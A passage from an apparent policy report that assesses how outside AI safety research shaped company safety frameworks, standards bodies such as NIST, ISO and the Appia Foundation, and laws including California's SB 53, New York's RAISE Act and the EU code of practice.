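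- On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft list of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with a focus on agents. Comments close on 18 December.
- On 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a consultation that runs until 22 February. "SI" is the administration's term for AI, and NIST now abbreviates the centre's name as CAISSI.

The uplift draft is probably the best opportunity for the researchers in these cases to have influence. Anthropic's long laboratory trial showed how hard it is to measure uplift, or how much a model helps people. Groups such as SecureBio have relevant experience, and if they publish dated comments, others can later compare those comments with the final text.

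NIST also consults people in person. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended a workshop in May 2026 on handling AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on their views. One researcher's influence is hard to trace through an event that large.

Other parts of the US government are less open. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. If decisions about testing move from NIST to offices that publish less, researchers could still have the right to comment on technical guidance but no longer be able to see how the government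 applies it.

### ISO's management standard

ISO and its partner organisation IEC write international AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. As at JTC 21, researchers usually join through a national standards body, and working documents are confidential. ISO sells most finished standards. An institute can have real influence this way, but it has to pay for someone's time over several years and can show outsiders very little of what that person achieved.

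SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI. A certificate shows that a company has processes for assessing risks and correcting problems, not that a particular model is safe. ISO published the standard in December 2023, three months after METR proposed responsible scaling policies, so the proposal came too late to have much effect on it. Researchers have a better chance of influencing revisions or new standards on testing.

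### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also write guidance without a standards body. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its aims include identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives three purposes for outside assessments: confirming a developer's claim, testing it with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. According to the web edition, *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the report describes practices among member companies, for use "where appropriate".

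Outside researchers influenced the forum's report, at least indirectly. METR had been testing OpenAI's models since before GPT-4's release, and such work helped create the practices that the report describes. But the report starts from what an assessment can add to a developer's own work, while AEF-1, published four months later, starts from what evaluators need, including control over their methods and findings. A company could follow the forum's report and still keep the right to approve what an evaluator publishes.

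Sometimes the companies publish first. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed three tiers for information about biological tests, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Companies would publish some of it, share some only with trusted experts, and withhold the rest. STREAM, which appeared five months later, has a similar exception for hazardous details but requires an independent party to vouch for them. The researchers may have been responding to the companies, in which case the influence ran from industry to research.

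The annual report also describes a threshold for biological risk as an "emerging industry consensus". METR had proposed limits on this kind of ability in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI adopted them that year. Once companies present an idea as their consensus, a standards body may cite the companies without learning where the idea came from.

The forum also takes part in public consultations, and has published a response to the first draft of NIST's misuse guidance and a later comment on a planned NIST testing standard. So a large developer can address NIST both directly and through the forum, while most research institutes have only their own small staff.

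### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation launched in June 2026 to turn broad international standards into criteria that an assessor can check. It is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source software projects, and works under its Joint Development Foundation. Appia plans to produce testing criteria and guidelines for evaluating AI models, systems and applications.

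It also proposes that companies reuse evidence from their suppliers. For example, a bank that builds a tool for assessing loans on an OpenAI model could rely on OpenAI's evidence about the model and test only what the bank had added. This would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but any weakness in OpenAI's evidence would affect every customer that relied on it.

Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Launches Appia Foundation To Standardize Assessment Frameworks* names the 13 initial members: Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; the chip designer Arm; the payments company Mastercard; the industrial and electronics companies Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric and Ericsson; and Nemko, Naaia and Armilla AI, which sell services connected with assessment or compliance. None is a research institute, university or consumer group, and several would have to meet the criteria themselves.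 Appia's director, Craig Shank, says in Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifcations for AI* that people deserve to know whether the systems that decide on their loans, jobs and children's schools meet sound criteria, but no initial member represents those people.

The Appia Foundation invites others to join and says its members work together under the Joint Development Foundation's process. A small member's influence would depend on the rules about fees, votes and committee seats. At AAIF, another Linux Foundation body, each of the eight top-tier members has one representative on the technical committee. If Appia did the same, an institute could join and still have no vote on the most important technical decisions.

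Appia has promised to make its specifications publicly available, which would give outsiders more access than ISO does. No evidence yet shows that outside research has shaped any of these specifications.

### What researchers gain and lose when companies draft

Researchers can benefit from working with industry bodies. Companies that write a specification are likely to use it, so a researcher who persuades one of them may see results much sooner than one who joins an ISO committee. METR's influence on frontier safety frameworks, for example, began with one company. Member companies also know which tests are practical, and an institute that has already worked with OpenAI or Google could offer Appia a test it knows those companies can run.

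The main loss is the right to take part, since NIST has to accept a critic's comment, even if it then ignores it, while an industry body can leave the critic out. Researchers who depend on a member's goodwill may also propose only what that member is likely to accept. METR adjusted its process for the Frontier Risk Report to keep companies involved, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

Turning a standard into testable criteria can also involve non-technical judgments. For example, JTC 21's draft on risk management lets a provider set its own limit for acceptable risk. An industry body that wrote tests for such a clause could end up deciding which limits are normal, even if its members saw this as routine engineering. Independent researchers and affected groups would have the most to contribute at that stage, but Appia's current members include neither.

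Appia's specifications could later become ISO standards as well. The Joint Development Foundation can submit finished specifications to the joint ISO and IEC committee that oversees SC 42, and it has already done so with a specification on open-source licences. Researchers who missed the drafting could still object through a national body, but the text would be largely settled by then.

Appia could reduce these problems fairly cheaply by publishing drafts, taking comments from non-members, and giving a few research and consumer groups free seats with full voting rights. It would then be more open than ISO in most respects.

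### How far these bodies have adopted outside research

Work by RAND, GovAI and METR has clearly reached the first level of adoption, citation, in NIST's drafts, as has Barrett's paper on testing in the first misuse draft. The Berkeley profile has a weaker record, even though it was designed around NIST's own framework and offered to the agency directly. The misuse guidance would reach the second level if NIST published a final version that kept the clauses matching researchers' proposals. GovAI's advice on thresholds would then be the strongest case, although companies' existing practice would remain a good alternative explanation.

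The Frontier Model Forum's reports describe practices that outside evaluators helped create, but nothing in them can be traced to a particular proposal as clearly as OpenAI's changes to its gpt-oss tests can be traced to METR. At ISO and Appia, the evidence does not show that the research in these cases reached even the first level. NIST's record looks better partly because NIST is more open, and similar influence at ISO would be almost impossible to see.

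## Safer practice or legitimacy for self-regulation: the cases compared

Outside researchers have changed what frontier developers write more often than what they give up. Of the eight cases, counting company-wide audits separately from tests of individual models, only responsible scaling policies have reached the fourth level of adoption, a decision that requires the developer to give something up.

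| Case | Highest level of adoption | Evidence that the research caused it | What happened to the costly part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible scaling policies | Costly decision, at OpenAI and to a limited extent at Anthropic | Strong that METR shaped Anthropic's policy, weak that it was decisive, weaker still for OpenAI | Anthropic kept its safeguards against weapons misuse but dropped its promise to pause; OpenAI held back Astra for about a month |
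| RAND's security levels | Policy | Strong for the numbering and wording, weak for the underlying idea | Anthropic and Google DeepMind made level 4 depend on the rest of the industry |
| Outside testing | Procedure, at OpenAI | Strong for changes to tests, weak for release decisions | OpenAI kept its criteria for danger private |
| Company-wide audits | Policy, as a general promise | Weak | Companies choose the auditor and write the standard |
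| STREAM and AEF-1 | Procedure among evaluators; no clear citation by a developer | Weak | No developer has promised AEF-1's conditions to every evaluator |
| Scorecards and trackers | Policy, at G42 | Strong for SaferAI's advice to G42, weak for the effect of grades | Several graded companies weakened pledges to pause |
| European harmonised standards | None yet, since the text is still a draft | Very weak | Providers set their own limit for acceptable risk |
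| NIST, ISO and industry consortia | Citation, at NIST | Moderate for GovAI's advice on thresholds, none at ISO or Appia | NIST dropped advice to report to outsiders who could publicise failings |

### Why some cases went further

METR worked directly with companies in the two cases that went furthest, responsible scaling policies and outside testing. It gave advice while a company was still drafting its policy or designing its tests, and people there wanted the advice and could act on it. RAND had a similar advantage because 14 senior staff from frontier companies took part in its interviews. Its numbered levels are also easy to copy into a policy.

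Contact with companies isn't enough by itself. Experts from frontier developers commented on STREAM too, yet no developer is publicly known to have adopted it. One likely reason is that METR helped companies finish work they had already decided to do, while adopting STREAM would mean disclosing more than they had planned.

METR's two successes differ in when the company could judge what its commitment would require. OpenAI could estimate how much work each of METR's 17 recommendations on gpt-oss would take before it accepted any, so it had little reason to go back on its word. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause concerned models that did not exist yet, and nobody knew how much a pause would set the company back by the time one was due. A company can easily make such a promise and then find it very hard to keep. But a promise to pause, if kept, could have stopped a dangerous model, which advice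 on a single set of tests could never have done.

The ranking also partly reflects what has been made public. METR published its recommendations and OpenAI's responses, whereas CEN and CENELEC's rules would stop a researcher from revealing much of what happened in a meeting. Researchers may have had more influence on European standards than outsiders can see.

### The argument that research mainly lends legitimacy

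SaferAI made an early version of this argument in 2023. Its critique, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, accepted that developers should test for dangerous abilities and state what they must do before continuing. But other dangerous industries already did this, and they began by setting the highest probability of a given harm that they would accept. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years. In its first policy, Anthropic said only that a model at its ASL-3 level was "unlikely" to survive by itself in the real world. If such a model did survive, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

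The critique also predicted that companies would push policymakers to adopt responsible scaling policies with weak commitments, arguing that a pause was unrealistic, bad for innovation or dangerous in an international race. Policymakers would struggle to tell weak commitments from strong ones, because the differences lay in the details and nobody had quantified the risks. SaferAI also objected to METR's exception for companies with reckless competitors, which it called the "white knight clause", pointing out that no company thinks of itself as the bad one.

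Experiments on environmental policy suggest that voluntary measures could reduce the demand for law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The Seoul commitments and the White House Accord each have several leading AI developers as signatories, so they might have a similar effect. But answering questions in an experiment is different from voting in a legislature. Other experiments, on practices such as cage-free eggs, found that a company's announcement can increase support for a law, depending on people's politics.

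This can happen without executives being cynical. Zhu explains the pattern of changes in company frameworks with an idea from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, who described how organisations "decouple" their formal rules from their work. An organisation adopts a rule or creates a department partly because outsiders see it as a sign of good management, and it gains trust and resources whether or not the rule works. When the rule gets in the way, the organisation keeps it but separates it from the work. It leaves its goals vague, lets professionals settle problems informally, and avoids close inspection. A hospital, for instance, may record treatments carefully but keep poor records of whether patients were cured. Outsiders often cooperate by accepting certificates and job titles at face value.

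The companies' frameworks show some of these signs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. The assessment concluded that the frameworks worked better for improving a company's own risk management than for letting outsiders hold it to account.

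A company can also follow its rules faithfully and still miss their purpose. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* links this decoupling to growing internal complexity, constant reform and resources drained from an organisation's main goals. Karnofsky similarly worries that strict safety policies can lead staff to satisfy only the letter of a requirement, and can take safety-minded people away from more important work.

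Researchers who need access to models have a reason to soften their criticism, and METR has admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected its Frontier Risk Report. Companies can also benefit from naming outside organizations. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals in its first policy, and OpenAI listed outside reviewers' recommendations in the gpt-oss model card. A reader could easily take that list as approval of the release, although METR, one of the reviewers, never assessed whether OpenAI should release the model.

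### The argument that research makes practice safer

A published rule can help the more careful people inside a company win internal disagreements. Karnofsky's main example is Anthropic's jailbreak protections. He accepts that this works only where some staff take the policy seriously, so such a rule gives little reassurance about a company without them.

A voluntary practice can also show legislators that a rule is workable. In 2023 METR described responsible scaling policies as a testbed, and hoped regulators could later draw on procedures that companies had tried and hire the people who had run them. METR did not want the law simply to copy the companies, and it expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

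*RSPs are pauses done right*, a 2023 post by an Anthropic employee, criticized campaigners for a pause for having no coherent policy and called enacting good responsible scaling policies basically necessary as a first step. A reader of SaferAI's critique similarly argued that putting such policies into law early would make stronger laws easier to pass later. The reader expected lawmakers to keep returning to the subject as AI became more important to the economy, and thought SaferAI's position made sense only if AI advanced so quickly that legislators never got another chance.

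That disagreement about speed is one of the most important, because a weak first law does little harm if legislators can strengthen it in time, but may use up their best opportunity if they can't. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, more than three years after METR's proposal. In the same period, OpenAI's models went from failing ARC Evals' tests of self-replication to being rated "critical" for hacking.

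Published frameworks also let critics make embarrassing comparisons between companies' words and their conduct. Zhu could count weakened commitments only because companies had published them, and outsiders knew that Grok 4 exceeded xAI's cybersecurity thresholds only because xAI had put thresholds in a draft.

### How frameworks became law

California and New York have passed laws requiring large frontier developers to have safety frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice requires them of its signatories. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. They have some stake in this, since their GovAI colleague Markus Anderljung helped lead the drafting of the EU code, but the content of the rules supports their claim.

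California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the California Legislature's summary. They must also publish reports about their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. A company can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Legislators left the choice of safeguards largely to the companies. According to the text of the act (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025), its aim is transparency, and safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

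The California Legislature's analysis lists Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors. None of them is among the institutes that first proposed frameworks, so if METR's idea reached the bill, it probably came through campaigners or the companies' own documents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states.

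New York soon moved closer to that blueprint. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December and negotiated amendments to it in March 2026. Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

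The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the main duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California. For any company above that threshold, the maximum first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so bad publicity would probably be a greater worry.

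The law firm Davis Polk explains that the final law still requires large developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law also gives New York's financial regulator broad power to make rules. The regulator might be able to demand more detail without a new act.

The EU code has stricter requirements for keeping frameworks up to date. Signatories have to review their framework at least once a year and give the European AI Office each update within five business days, according to Zhu. The AI Office can therefore compare successive versions.

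METR's hope for a testbed has largely been met, but legislators have not yet demanded the higher standards it expected. Karnofsky conceded in February 2026 that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under defined conditions. He attributed this to policymakers caring a great deal about what companies can do without slowing down, which makes it much easier for them to require existing practices than new ones. His concession is fairly credible because he originally promoted the policies partly to make later regulation easier. But it also helps his case for the 2026 rewrite, which concentrates on measures that Anthropic thinks it can achieve without slowing down.

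His explanation supports both arguments. If legislators copy what companies do, a good voluntary practice can spread to companies that would never have chosen it. But companies then also decide what legislators can copy, and a safeguard that none of them has adopted, such as RAND's level 4, will look impractical. Karnofsky had hoped that, if political support was strong, regulation would require at least as much as voluntary policies did. The two American laws mostly require no more than those policies. The EU code goes somewhat further than common practice by calling for measurable risk tiers and an explanation of every update.

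Compulsory frameworks may also encourage companies to promise less. If a state can fine a company for breaking its framework, the company's lawyers will prefer commitments that are hard to break, such as a plan to consider something "as appropriate". Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits there from its Responsible Scaling Policy without saying so in its account of the revision. Zhu groups moves of this kind with weakenings, but this one could make the commitments easier to enforce if regulators treat the compliance document as the binding one. Outsiders can read that document's list of changes but cannot check them, because Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions.

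### Company lobbying on these laws

Frontier developers have disagreed about state regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic said, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a less strict bill, and Newsom signed it.

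SB 1047, which required new safeguards, failed, while the bill that mostly required existing practice passed. This is what one would expect from SaferAI's critique, and voluntary frameworks may have made the milder bill look sufficient. But SB 1047 also required developers to write safety protocols. The companies' frameworks could have served as a model for that bill too, so they did not automatically favour a mild law.

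Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence about its motives. A company that already publishes a framework spends little to comply and benefits if its competitors have to publish one too, but it might also sincerely want the law. Campaigning for a rule that required Anthropic to make an expensive change would be stronger evidence.

In New York, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, targeted the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. That shows how strongly some people in the industry felt about such laws, but it does not explain why Hochul softened this one. She may have responded to lobbying, to the problems she said the bill had, or to the convenience of having the same rules as California. In Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory reports heavy industry lobbying over the AI Act, but the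 code still contains duties that most companies had not taken on voluntarily.

### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Companies keep cheap commitments and drop expensive ones | Mostly true, but Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's delay of Astra are exceptions |
| Legitimacy | Voluntary policies prevent legislation | False in California, New York and the EU, though the state laws require few specific safeguards |
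| Legitimacy | Companies are less open about weakening a policy than about strengthening it | True only if vague announcements count as silence |
| Legitimacy | Researchers who need access hold back criticism | Partly true, but METR also published the advice that OpenAI had not followed |
| Safer practice | Staff use a policy to obtain expensive safeguards | True at Anthropic, mainly on Karnofsky's word |
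| Safer practice | Legislators adopt what companies have tried | True for frameworks and public reporting |
| Safer practice | Legislators then raise the standard | Not yet, and New York lowered its penalties towards California's |
| Safer practice | Critics use published promises to change companies' behaviour | Critics use them often, with little sign that companies respond |

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when fewer companies had published voluntary frameworks, and signed SB 53 a year later when more had. If such frameworks simply prevented legislation, California should have become less likely to act as more companies published them. The frameworks may still have limited what the law required, but that is much harder to test, because without them legislators might have passed a stricter law or no law at all.

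SaferAI's scepticism about gradual improvement has held up better. Companies often defended their early policies as first versions that would become more ambitious. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* asked for an example of any industry where this had happened within five years. Since then, most of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced have loosened them, though companies have also added many new commitments.

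However, Anthropic has moved towards SaferAI's position in one respect. SaferAI wanted companies to admit that their policies were voluntary and might not be sufficient, and to identify rules that would be sufficient. In 2026 Anthropic separated its own commitments from a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which has much the same effect. Anthropic is not publicly known to have credited SaferAI with the change, and its difficulties with its own policy explain it well enough. SaferAI also wanted companies to combine the admission with a push for sufficient regulation, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less on regulation than its own reasoning calls for.

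### How one policy can do both

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy fits both arguments. It led staff to build classifiers that probably make it harder to misuse Claude for weapons. But Anthropic also promised in the policy for more than two years that it would stop if it could not keep the risks acceptable, then removed the promise before having to act on it, so the company got credit for a sacrifice it never made. This combination is consistent with Meyer and Rowan's view that people in a decoupled organisation could be entirely sincere, and that public commitments could lead them to work harder behind the scenes.

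A policy's targets partly determine whether it improves safety or mainly improves appearances. Karnofsky favours ambitious but achievable goals, but the company usually decides which goals those are. Outside researchers could test the company's judgement by publishing their own estimates of a safeguard's cost and how long it would take. RAND's descriptions of its higher security levels already provide some of the material for such estimates.

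Outside verification can also help, but the chemical industry's experience is discouraging. Its American self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, did not originally require outside checks. Between 1988 and 2001, plants owned by participating companies raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants owned by other companies. The programme began requiring outside certification in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) analysed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

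One possible explanation is that a certifier who looks only for the right procedures may never ask whether they reduce pollution. The auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire could have the same problem if they only compare a company's practices with its own standard. They would learn more by measuring results, such as how long skilled testers need to get past a safeguard or steal a file that stands in for a model's weights.

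Disclosing revisions makes it harder for a company to keep the credit for a promise it has weakened. Zhu's proposed duty to list every material change would help most if somebody checked the lists. The AI Office is well placed to do this because it already receives the updated frameworks. Graders could help by stating which version of a policy they scored and scoring it again after each revision, so that a company can't keep a good grade for a commitment it no longer makes.

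Independent funding protects researchers from financial pressure by AI companies. METR could publish the advice that OpenAI had not followed partly because OpenAI was not paying it. But independent funding does not guarantee access to models, and money from donors who own shares in AI companies is harder to call independent. A legal right to examine models would make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill. The EU code provides for independent external evaluators, though how much it protects them will depend on the AI Office's requirements for their independence and qualifications.

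Researchers also have some control over how much legitimacy they lend to self-regulation. When METR introduced responsible scaling policies, it wrote that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. A researcher who advises a company on a new policy could go further and publish a list of what the policy leaves out and which safeguards the law should require. The company might be less eager to ask for advice on those terms, but legislators who wanted to copy the policy would know what was missing.
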